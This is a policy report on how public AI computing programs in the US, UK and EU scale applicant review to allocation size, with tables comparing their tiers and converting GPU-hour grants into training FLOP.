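# Scaling user scrutiny to allocation size in public AI computing programs

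## What does it mean to match scrutiny to the size of a computing grant?

A public AI computing program gives researchers, and often companies, time on computers built for artificial intelligence. Governments pay for most of the hardware, and users usually pay nothing. Applicants can typically get a little time by filling out a short form, but those who want a lot must write a longer proposal and wait for experts to review it. Program managers adopted this practice to share out scarce machines. Since at least 2022, AI policy researchers have proposed also using it to screen for dangerous projects.

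### The programs and their users

Britain's program offers AI computing to academia and industry on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic science, launched the American counterpart, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia and Microsoft. The foundation is now making NAIRR permanent, with a new operations center, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Another US program, ACCESS, allocates time on research computers for work in any field.

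Governments started public AI computing programs because AI research had grown too expensive for most universities. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a blueprint for the American program, put the cost of training the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero at more than $25 million. That is over a quarter of the yearly budget of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, a leading academic center in the field. Companies produced 11 of the 15 well-known AI advances from 2012 to 2018 that the blueprint examined, including all eight that came after 2014.

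Universities are the heaviest users of the British machines. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects on them during the period covered by a government-commissioned evaluation. Companies apply too, and the NAIRR Task Force (2023), which planned the American program, wanted startups and small businesses to be able to use it for their own research and development.

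A graduate student might request 1,000 GPU-hours to test a thesis idea, while a company might request 1,000,000 to train its own model. The larger request is realistic, since the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in 2026, let both academics and companies ask for up to 1.4 million GPU-hours.

### Hours, allocations and training runs

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the main chip for AI work. It was first made for drawing images, but it suits AI because it does many simple calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. The student's request would occupy one GPU day and night for about six weeks, and the company's would occupy a thousand GPUs for the same period.

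Some programs count in node-hours instead. A node is a whole server, usually with four to eight GPUs, and a node-hour is one server reserved for one hour. Isambard-AI, run by the Bristol center BriCS, has four GPUs per node, so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours, according to BriCS's *Accounting* guide. There the student's request comes to 250 node-hours and the company's to 250,000. On a machine with eight GPUs per node, the same requests would come to half as many node-hours, so anyone comparing two programs has to check the unit first.

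An allocation is an award of such hours, limited in amount and duration, and works like a prepaid budget. BriCS's *How Isambard works* explains how the hours are used. The user writes a script that sets out the work and the hardware it needs, then submits it as a "job". Scheduling software holds the job in a queue until enough chips are free, runs it, and releases the chips for the next user. A job will not start if the project has fewer hours left than it requests, and any hours left when the project ends are lost. Commercial cloud customers usually pay for computing as they use it. In a public program, someone decides the total in advance, so reviewers can ask questions before any computing happens.

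The most demanding use of these hours is the training run, in which an AI model learns. The computer passes examples through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. Bigger models and more data both require more hours. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) cites Google's PaLM, a leading language model of its day. Its training took more than 64 days on thousands of chips, at an estimated cloud price of $9 million to $23 million. Such figures usually leave out the trials that came before the final run.

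Plenty of AI research doesn't involve a run of that kind. Heim and Anderljung estimate that one published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, probably used less than $100 of computing, because the researchers only had to question an existing model. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on narrower material, also costs far less than training one from scratch. The student could use the 1,000 hours for any of these, and a reviewer can't tell which from the number alone.

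### Who, what for, and how much

Reviewers of a computing request can examine the applicant, the purpose, and the amount. An application can pass one of these checks and fail another.

Checking the applicant means verifying that people, and the organizations behind them, are who they claim to be. For a student, this can be as simple as checking an email address. ACCESS requires one that matches the applicant's institution and refuses Gmail addresses, and the British funding agency UK Research and Innovation sets a similar rule in its call *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Such an address shows little more than that a university has given someone an account. Companies require more checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which borrows its approach from banking, suggests that cloud companies ask for proof of incorporation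 and treat the location of a customer's real owners as a possible warning sign.

The principal investigator leads an allocated project and answers for its use, but other members also spend its hours. On the Bristol machine, BriCS cannot limit how much any one member uses. Verifying the company's research director therefore provides little information about the twenty engineers who will run the jobs.

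Identity verification mostly provides accountability. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role computing providers could play in AI regulation, describes it as useful for making sure customers follow the rules and for enforcing penalties when they don't. Verifying a user's name and employer does not rule out a bad plan.

The purpose is harder to check. A reviewer can judge the student's purpose from a paragraph about a thesis. But if the company truthfully says that it intends to train a general-purpose language model, the reviewer still won't know what people will do with it. Heim and Anderljung make this point about narrower systems too, since someone could use an AI drug-discovery tool to design toxic substances. They conclude that knowing a model's intended use is not enough. Applicants can also lie or change their minds partway through, so Heim and Anderljung want spot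 checks on whether projects use their hours as described. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests that providers watch for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training from a customer who claimed only to be running a finished model.

The remaining item to check is the amount of computing requested. The NAIRR Pilot asked applicants how many core, node or GPU hours they needed and how the total broke down into separate computations. Our student might list fifty experiments of 20 GPU-hours each, and the company might list one long training run and a series of shorter trials. Someone who knows the field can judge whether these figures are reasonable, which also gives some evidence about the project's purpose. If the company asks for 1,000,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune a small model to read invoices, it has either miscalculated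 badly or left something out. But even an impeccable budget does not show that a project is safe.

### Rationing and safety

There are two quite different reasons to look harder at the company than at the student, and it is easy to run them together.

The older reason for matching scrutiny to grant size is rationing. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so the company's million hours would occupy the entire machine for more than a week, while the student's thousand would occupy it for eleven minutes. Other users would hardly notice if reviewers approved a badly planned student project, but a badly planned company project would waste a week of a national supercomputer. ACCESS gives roughly this explanation for its own rising scrutiny. It wants an easy path for the many researchers with small needs, and it has to choose among requests when demand exceeds supply. That pressure is growing in Britain.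 Salmon notes that capacity was sufficient during the period under evaluation, but that the evaluators already saw signs of demand running up against the machines' limits.

Computing grants go through merit review, in which experts judge a proposal's scientific value, its method and how efficiently it would use the machine. ACCESS has four criteria, none of which addresses danger: suitable methods, a suitable research plan, efficient use of resources, and a fit with any research grant that supports the work. The NAIRR Task Force called for review grounded in scientific integrity and ethics, but said the aim was to allocate resources fairly and transparently.

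The newer reason is safety. Heim and Anderljung, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made an early case for it in their 2022 comments. They proposed that the more computing a project receives, the more care both the program and the researchers should take over its risks. The student would describe the project, sign a code of conduct and accept possible spot checks. The company might face an extended review, outside audits, "red team" exercises in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and rules on publishing or releasing the result.

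Heim and Anderljung argue that models tend to perform better when developers train them with more computing, and that better models can do more good or harm. The amount of computing therefore gives a rough advance indication of how much a model might matter. It is also practical to use because it is a number, whereas researchers have no agreed measure of the quality of training data. Heim and Anderljung did not want to rely on it alone, and suggested stricter requirements for sensitive uses such as health care, whatever the size of the project.

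If the government doubled the size of the machine and half of it stood idle, the rationing reason for questioning the company would mostly disappear, but the safety reason would be as strong as before. The two reasons also call for different remedies. When hours are short, a committee can settle the matter by giving the company half of what it asked for. But half of a dangerous project may still be dangerous, and the model will still exist after the allocation ends.

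The two kinds of review also need different reviewers. ACCESS draws its reviewers for large requests from experts in computational science and engineering, who can spot wasteful code. Judging whether a biology model could help someone make a pathogen takes different expertise. A program that adds safety review to its existing tiers can reuse its forms, deadlines and practice of asking more of larger projects, but it still needs reviewers with that expertise.

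ACCESS already bars users with links to organizations on several US government restriction lists. This security rule applies to the student and the company alike, so its scrutiny does not grow with the size of the allocation.

### Why use tiers at all

A tier is a band of request sizes that share the same requirements, and a threshold is the amount at which a request moves up to the next tier. Examining every request closely would be difficult because reviewers are few, and at ACCESS the experts who judge large requests are volunteers. Close examination also burdens applicants, especially the newcomers and small colleges that public programs aim to help. Stanford HAI recommended default access for most researchers, with a competitive process only for those who need more, largely because this would keep administrative costs low.

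The safety version of the argument also assumes that most users are harmless. This is plausible, since the small projects that ACCESS has in mind include classroom exercises, thesis work and tests of whether a program runs properly on a new machine. If dangerous projects are rare and the worst of them need a lot of computing, then an hour spent questioning the company is much more useful than an hour spent questioning the student.

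A light check on a student who receives 1,000 GPU-hours is safe only to the extent that this amount of computing cannot do much damage, which is open to doubt. Small grants may be enough for some kinds of harm, particularly when the applicant starts from a model that someone else has already trained. Heim and Anderljung observed that the best protein-folding models took much less computing than the best language models, and they thought that thresholds should probably vary by field.

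The other doubt is that a company could try to avoid the questions asked of a million-hour project by splitting it into many smaller requests, each of which looks as innocent as the student's. A lower threshold would help with both problems, since it would bring more small projects under review and force an evader to file more applications. But it would also send reviewers many more student requests, and the tiers are meant to save reviewers' time.

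## How do public programs scale review today?

ACCESS and NAIRR in the United States, the AI Research Resource in Britain and the AI Factories in the European Union all use ascending tiers. The AI Factories are centers that offer supercomputer time and expert help. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that allocates time on Europe's public supercomputers, runs the AI Factories' access calls.

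The table below follows the programs' own rules. The ACCESS rows use its allocation policies and *Project Types*, and the AI Factories rows use EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* and its pages on each tier. The NAIRR rows use the procedure in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), and the British rows use UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* and its pages for smaller requests.

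| Program and tier | Size | Duration | Documents | Review | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | Up to 400,000 credits | Length of the supporting grant, or 12 months | Abstract | Eligibility and suitability check | Usually within two weeks |
| ACCESS Discover | Up to 1,500,000 credits | Length of the supporting grant, or 12 months | One page | Eligibility and suitability check | Usually within two weeks |
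| ACCESS Accelerate | Up to 3,000,000 credits | Length of the supporting grant, or 12 months | Three to five pages | Members of the expert review committee | Usually within two weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | No upper limit | 12 months | Up to ten pages, plus up to five on code performance | Full expert panel | Twice a year, about six weeks after the deadline |
| NAIRR start-up | Under a cap | Up to 3 months | Online form, optional page | Short review | Within two weeks |
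| NAIRR full request | Above the start-up cap | Up to 12 months | Up to three pages | Two or more peer reviewers, then a matching committee | Within three months |
| EuroHPC Playground | Small | 1 to 3 months | Brief application | Eligibility and technical check | Two working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | Application at any time | First come, first served | Four working days |
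| EuroHPC Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 12 months | Application by a cut-off date | Selection by evaluation | After each cut-off date |
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Online form and two attachments | Program staff | About one month until access |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Online form and attachments | Program staff | At most two weeks until access |
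| UK AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | Online form and application form | Fellow applicants | Earliest start 38 days after the deadline |

Allocation sizes are hard to compare because the units differ. A principal investigator exchanges ACCESS credits for time on a particular computer at a rate that varies by machine, so 400,000 credits can yield quite different numbers of hours.

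NAIRR has only two sizes of research request, start-up and full. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, note that the program caps the amounts in a start-up request. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on full requests. Some NAIRR allocations don't involve GPU-hours, so a threshold in GPU-hours would not apply to them. For example, one sample request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent is for $16,000 of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, to answer questions from users of a public data service.

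Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's new operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to NSF, the center will operate the national NAIRR portal and move "appropriate functions" of the pilot into the permanent program. Neither announcement changes the tiers or review rules, so the rows above describe the pilot's procedure.

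The US Department of Energy's INCITE program, which awards time on some of the country's largest supercomputers, has no small tier. Its awards range from about 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. Proposals undergo a peer review of the science and a technical review of the computing. On a machine with four GPUs per node, the smallest award would be about 2 million GPU-hours, more than any project could request under Britain's AI Open Access call.

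### Small requests

The student who wants 1,000 GPU-hours for a thesis would find it easy to apply to ACCESS. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* asks Explore applicants for a summary of the planned work, a résumé and a few details such as the field of science. A graduate student also needs a signed letter from an advisor who agrees to guide the computing. ACCESS then checks that the student is eligible and that the requested machine suits the work. A Discover application also requires one page on the project's aims and the hardware, storage and software it needs. Applicants who don't know what they need can ask for advice.

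The student must exchange the credits for hours on a chosen machine before computing can start. The center that runs the machine can approve, reduce or refuse the exchange, depending on whether the machine suits the work and has room for it. Explore, Discover and Accelerate projects all go through this second check.

NAIRR start-up projects let researchers try out one machine for up to three months, often to measure how much computing a full project would need. Researchers then include these measurements in their request for the full project.

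Europe's lightest tier is even faster. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), small companies and newcomers submit a brief application, and staff check only whether the applicant is eligible and the plan is technically workable. Those who pass get time on a first-come, first-served basis. The next tier, described in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, is for companies that already know how to use such machines. It allows up to 50,000 GPU-hours, fifty times what the student wants, and approval takes only two working days longer.

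Britain's Gateway tier gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours. One member of the delivery team reads each application and considers whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and who will benefit, and how it supports government priorities. The team sorts applications into three ranked groups and draws lots where there aren't enough hours for everyone in a group, with priority for first-time users. UKRI aims to do this every two weeks.

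Rapid Access gives twice as much computing as Gateway, yet applicants wait about half as long. The shorter wait suits Rapid Access, which UKRI designed to help small and medium-sized businesses respond quickly to the market. But it also means that British review does not increase steadily with allocation size, and among the smaller tiers it depends more on the type of applicant than on the number of hours.

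Rapid Access reviewers ask whether the applicant's compliance information has raised any concerns. Gateway reviewers asked the same question under guidance from November 2025 (UKRI, 2025), but the current Gateway criteria do not include it.

### Larger requests

At ACCESS, expert review begins with the Accelerate tier. Applicants must have a well-defined plan that estimates how many hours the work will take and how those hours divide into separate computations. Members of the Allocation Review Committee read the proposal and can recommend a smaller Discover award instead. The policies allow three to five pages for the project description, although the application instructions still specify three.

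The company that wants 1,000,000 GPU-hours would need the top tier of any of these programs. At ACCESS, it would first have to agree to publish its work, because the program does not support proprietary research and screens companies' proposals for openness. It would then have to write a main document of up to ten pages that states the research questions, lists the computations needed to answer them, and calculates the computing resources each would use.

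In a separate document of up to five pages, the company must show how well its code performs. For the machines in greatest demand, this requires test runs on the same machine the company wants to use. Reviewers are especially interested in scaling, or how much faster a program runs on more chips. Ideally, a job would run 64 times as fast on 64 GPUs as on one. Real programs fall short because chips spend time exchanging data and waiting for one another, and a large shortfall would waste many of the computing hours.

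ACCESS assigns each Maximize request to reviewers who know the field, and may seek comments from outside experts if nobody on the committee does. The full panel then meets to discuss the requests and recommend an amount for each, without considering how many hours are available. If the recommendations add up to far more than the machines can supply, staff apply a formula that cuts large awards more deeply than small ones.

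The scoring guide allows the panel to reject a request that fails to describe what other computing the applicant can use, such as an INCITE award or a university cluster, or that leaves out the performance data. Poor justification of the requested hours is the main reason ACCESS reduces or refuses requests.

NAIRR reviewers work from a shorter document but look for similar things. At least two of them read each full request, and the number depends on its size and complexity. They assess the project's fit with national priorities, readiness, technical feasibility, and need for the resources, as well as the team's experience and the estimate of computing required. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines and may change the amounts.

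Much of this review consists of checking arithmetic, as Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests show. One applicant asks for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicant cites earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but never explains how these add up to the total. In a stronger request, the applicant lists 200 training runs across four tasks and calculates the total from the measured compute use of an earlier run. The total is 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip. A reviewer can follow this calculation and see what the applicant plans to train.

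In Europe, companies that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours must apply by a cut-off date and compete. Scientists use a separate route. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) provides for technical review and expert peer review of every proposal, on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. In an earlier call for AI projects, reviewers gave up to five points per criterion, and EuroHPC JU (2024) required at least three on each and ten in total. Proposals that passed received time in order of arrival, regardless of score, until the hours ran out.

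### Applicants who review one another

Britain's AI Open Access call, the route to the largest British allocations in the table, used an unusual method called distributed peer review. Each applicant had to review up to five other applications of varying sizes. Applicants who did not submit their reviews on time lost their chance of an award.

UKRI's guide for these reviewers, *Additional Information* (2026), gives them three to four weeks. They rate each application from one to five stars and write at least 250 words of comments, which go to the applicant unedited. To stop reviewers marking down their rivals, UKRI divides applicants into pools so that nobody's scores affect the ranking of their own application. As with Gateway, the ratings sort applications into three groups, and UKRI can draw lots within the top and middle groups. Program staff make the final decision.

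The method saves UKRI the work of recruiting outside reviewers and convening panels. The number of reviewers also grows with the number of applications, which matters in a program that plans to expand its computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

*AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a British call published in November of that year, offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours, and an appointed panel of independent experts assessed the applications. Months later, the 2026 call raised the maximum to 1.4 million and replaced the panel with fellow applicants. The change may be reasonable for sharing out hours fairly, but it looks like a step backward for safety screening, because independent experts chosen for the task no longer review the largest projects.

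Within the call, the size of a request made little difference to how it was reviewed. Projects asking for 50,000 GPU-hours and 1.4 million GPU-hours used the same form and faced the same criteria. The guide encourages, but does not require, longer comments on the largest proposals. However, the stakes for the program were much higher with large projects. The UK government set aside about 8 million GPU-hours for the whole call, and six projects of the maximum size would have exceeded that.

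### Checks that grow with size

Evidence of efficiency is the requirement that increases most consistently with allocation size. Explore applicants don't have to show that their code runs efficiently, Accelerate applicants must estimate and explain the hours they need, and Maximize applicants must supply measurements. NAIRR goes from an optional page for smaller requests to a full calculation for larger ones. Programs ask for this evidence because they are rationing computing time.

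Scientific review also increases with request size, but less than the page limits do. If a funding agency has already reviewed a project's science, ACCESS does not review it again, even for a Maximize request. The panel checks only that the computing fits the grant. An applicant without such a grant has to defend the science for a request of any size, though in less depth when the request is small. So a student with no funding may have to justify a project's scientific merit when a professor with a grant and a much larger request does not.

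Europe similarly relies on earlier decisions. According to EuroHPC JU (2025), companies with certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds startups, pass without further evaluation and get priority. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but it would work poorly for safety review unless the first reviewers had also considered danger. They also may not have known how much computing the project would later receive.

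Programs also set stricter requirements for who can lead larger projects. Graduate students can lead Explore and Discover projects at ACCESS, but not Accelerate or Maximize ones. In Britain, the leader of a Gateway project needs only a contract that outlasts the project, while an academic leading an AI Open Access project must be at least a lecturer or the equivalent. Leaders of larger projects therefore tend to have more to lose if something goes wrong.

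Some programs also consider applicants' experience. AI Open Access reviewers considered whether applicants had used GPUs before and could show that their research now depended on having more. An earlier UKRI tier, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, covered requests for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours and expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. For those who hadn't, the first month served as a trial, and UKRI held back part of the hours until the project had proved workable, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. A good record shows that a team can carry out its plans, but not whether those plans are harmless.

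### Checks that stay the same

Identity checks hardly change from one tier to the next. The ACCESS email rule described earlier applies to everyone on every project. ACCESS (2025) announced the rule that September in response to guidance from the National Science Foundation. ACCESS will not process a project's further requests if any member's email address doesn't match their organization. People without an organization, such as retired or self-employed researchers, can no longer take part.

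Under this rule, ACCESS relies mostly on universities and employers to identify users, and it makes the principal investigator responsible for ensuring that every added user is eligible. That may be enough for the student, whose advisor has also signed a letter. The company's project would go through the same email check, even though it might have far more users and a thousand times as many hours.

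The US government restriction lists mentioned earlier also apply regardless of allocation size. They include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations named on it, and two lists kept by the Defense Department. Individual computing centers can add their own restrictions on foreign collaborators. Applying the same rule to every allocation is reasonable here, because a banned organization could benefit from a small allocation too.

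NAIRR also requires institutional email addresses, and users are supposed to work through eligible organizations based in the United States. A few of its machines are open only to citizens, regardless of the size of the request.

British applicants sign in through their university, or by email if it doesn't belong to the shared login service, according to UKRI's *AIRR Portal* (2025). All current British tiers are also subject to the Trusted Research and Innovation policy, which covers integrity and security in international partnerships. Applicants for AI Open Access complete a section on this policy, but the fellow applicants who score the proposals do not score that section.

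The American programs also apply the same publicity requirement to allocations of every size. ACCESS publishes the principal investigator's name, institution, project title and abstract for every award, and NAIRR lists its projects in a similar way. This gives outsiders a chance to notice a harmful project, though it doesn't stop one from starting.

### Ethics and safety

None of these programs' published criteria include a separate safety review for larger requests. Britain's criteria come closest, with an ethics question that is scored for requests starting at 50,000 GPU-hours.

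The last of the four criteria for AI Open Access is "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations, including how to manage these considerations". The November 2025 call for science projects used the same words without the part about managing them. The tier for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours asked slightly more of applicants, who had to show that they had identified and evaluated the relevant issues and knew how to handle them. The current Gateway and Rapid Access criteria do not mention ethics.

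The criterion is broad and does not specify which risks to discuss, so an answer may or may not reveal a serious one. An applicant who plans to train a model on data about viruses might explain how the team will control access to it, and a reviewer could mark the application down if the explanation was poor. But the applicant could equally write about patient privacy or biased data and not mention misuse.

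The ethics section of UKRI's standard form for research grants has additional questions on research misuse, animals, human participants in health research, and genetically modified organisms, according to UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*. The scored criteria for the computing calls don't mention misuse. Engineering biology is a priority area for AI Open Access, so a question about misuse would have been relevant to at least some applicants.

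The review method weakens the ethics criterion further. UKRI warns reviewers that they may receive applications from outside their own discipline, so a materials scientist could judge the risks of a biology model. Reviewers also give the whole application a single star rating. Three stars means that it meets most of the criteria, so an application with a poor answer on ethics could still get three stars if the rest is good. And reviewers who spot a danger can't report it privately on the form. The applicant will read their comments, and UKRI tells them to leave the hidden notes box empty because it won't use anything written there.

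EuroHPC JU's call for scientific projects has "a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence", but the announcement doesn't define the term, and ethics is not one of the three criteria it names. The phrase describes the kind of work EuroHPC JU hopes to support. It applies to the whole call and doesn't tie any ethical check to the size of the request.

The American programs address the safety of applicants' projects only indirectly. One of NAIRR's priorities is research that makes AI easier to interpret, more secure and more trustworthy. This encourages safety research but is not a check on whether applicants' own projects are safe. Applicants must also declare restrictions on their code or data, such as export controls or rules on health records. They do this under support needs, alongside software and setup, and the information helps the program choose a suitable machine. An honest answer might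 alert a reviewer to a sensitive project, but a model trained entirely on public data can still be dangerous.

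## How much model training would each allocation buy?

Applicants ask for hours, but researchers usually measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²³, which is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Converting hours to FLOP lets a program compare grants on different machines with each other and with models that companies have already trained.

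### The conversion

The formula has four terms:

training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

There are 3,600 seconds in an hour. The peak is the manufacturer's stated top speed for the chip. Utilization is the share of that speed a real training run achieves, often 30 to 40 percent.

The H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, according to Nvidia. At 40 percent utilization, one GPU-hour yields 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same figure applies to Isambard-AI in Bristol and to DeltaAI, a machine at the University of Illinois that ACCESS allocates. Both use Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor, according to ACCESS's *DeltaAI* page.

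The table below applies this rate to every row except the last. The European sizes come from EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025). Some European machines have slower chips than the H100.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The student's request | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| ACCESS Explore, upper limit | 3,000 | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
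| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| ACCESS Discover, upper limit | 11,250 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10²² |
| ACCESS Accelerate, upper limit | 22,500 | 3.2 × 10²² |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, upper limit | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10²² |
| UK AI Open Access, smallest | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10²² |
| The company's request | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| UK AI Open Access, largest | 1,400,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
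| EuroHPC Large Scale, largest | 2,400,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| INCITE, 2 million node-hours on Frontier | 8,000,000 on AMD chips | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

The formula can also convert a training run's total FLOP into GPU time. The round numbers 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP recur in AI rules, and runs of those sizes need about 70,000, 7 million and 70 million H100-hours respectively. If Isambard-AI did nothing else, its 5,448 GPUs would reach 10²³ in 13 hours, 10²⁵ in 54 days and 10²⁶ in almost 18 months.

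The smallest AI Open Access grant falls a little short of 10²³ FLOP, and the largest provides about a fifth of 10²⁵. The 8 million GPU-hours that the UK government set aside for the whole call would yield about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### ACCESS credits and Frontier node-hours

The ACCESS rows need an extra conversion because ACCESS awards credits. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, one credit is worth roughly an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, and a GPU-hour takes more than one credit.

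Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* page advises local researchers to use Explore or Discover for anything under 11,250 H100-hours. Discover's limit is 1,500,000 credits, so an H100-hour on DeltaAI takes about 133 credits. The University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* lists 7 GPU-hours for 1,000 credits, or about 143 credits per hour. The difference is probably rounding, since 1,000 credits would cover 7.5 hours at the Illinois rate. At the Michigan rate, a full Discover award would cover 10,500 hours.

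ACCESS releases half the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report, so a Discover project on DeltaAI begins with about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The conversion from credits to FLOP doesn't apply to Maximize projects, because ACCESS awards them time on particular machines instead of credits.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is one of the two machines that INCITE allocates. The usual maximum is 2 million node-hours, although INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* allows larger awards in 2027. Each node has four MI250X chips, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*. AMD (2022), which makes the chips, gives a peak of 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each, or 1,532 trillion per node. At 40 percent utilization, 2 million node-hours yield 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

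That may be slightly high. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) measured utilization of 38 percent for a model with 22 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), 36 percent for one with 175 billion, and 32 percent for one with a trillion. At those rates, the award would yield between 3.5 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Frontier figure is easy to get wrong by a factor of two because each MI250X contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs. Lockwood points out that Oak Ridge therefore counts eight GPUs per node, while AMD counts four. Multiplying Oak Ridge's eight by AMD's 383 trillion, which is the figure for a whole MI250X, doubles the result to 8.8 × 10²⁴, close to 10²⁵.

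### What moves the answer

The amount of training an allocation allows depends heavily on the type of chip. The older A100 has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than a third of the H100's. Researchers trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s at a French public supercomputer, and *BLOOM* (2022) reports a total of 1,082,990 GPU-hours, close to the company's request. At 40 percent utilization, that many hours would provide about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP on A100s and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on H100s.

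Programs may not know which chip to assume. A successful Gateway applicant gets 10,000 GPU-hours on either Isambard-AI, which has Nvidia chips, or Zenith, which UKRI says was built with AMD. The two grants provide the same number of GPU-hours even if one allows much more training.

The H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take up half as much space but are less precise, so developers usually keep some steps in 16-bit and gain less than a factor of two.

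Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit work on the H100. According to a datasheet from Nvidia (2024), such figures assume "sparsity", in which the chip skips numbers that developers have set to zero in a fixed pattern, and speeds are half as high without it. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the right figure is the "dense" peak of 989 trillion.

Utilization can fall outside the usual range of 30 to 40 percent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous material from training data, reports 558 trillion operations per second on each H100, or 56 percent of peak. That run used only 128 GPUs, and larger jobs tend to be less efficient. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), utilization on Frontier was around 40 percent for jobs on up to 4,096 of its half-chip processors and 32 percent on 16,384.

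A chip with a higher peak speed doesn't necessarily do more training per hour. If a newer chip had twice the H100's peak but reached only 20 percent utilization, an hour on it would yield the same 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP as an H100-hour at 40 percent. Adjusting for peak speed alone would then overestimate the training compute in a grant of hours on the new chip by a factor of two.

### Hours that don't go into the final model

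The formula assumes that the project spends every hour on one successful run, which never happens. The best public evidence comes from Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities trained on Alps, a public supercomputer. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the largest version, at 70 billion parameters, took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours. That is about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, or 32 percent utilization on H100-class chips.

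The 6 million GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and early performance problems. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that early production runs varied widely in speed, and that the team had to move its training data to faster storage because the original system couldn't supply it steadily. *Apertus* estimates that repeating the training run, with overheads included, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, nearly 50 percent more than the 6 million, and it lowers the yield to about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour.

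Projects also use GPU-hours for trials, tests and later refinement. For the next version of the model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 9 million GPU-hours allocated over the whole project, but only about 2 million in the logged training runs. At the standard rate, the allocation converts to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the logged runs to 2.8 × 10²⁴. Only the first figure exceeds 10²⁵, so a program that uses that threshold has to decide whether to count the whole allocation or just the logged training runs.

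Accounting rules can further reduce how much training an allocation buys. DeltaAI, which is run by the Illinois center NCSA, charges for the chips a job reserves, whether or not it uses them. NCSA's *Job Accounting* guide warns that a job needing one GPU and a lot of memory may be charged for two GPUs. NCSA considers refunds when a job fails for reasons beyond the user's control.

### Service units

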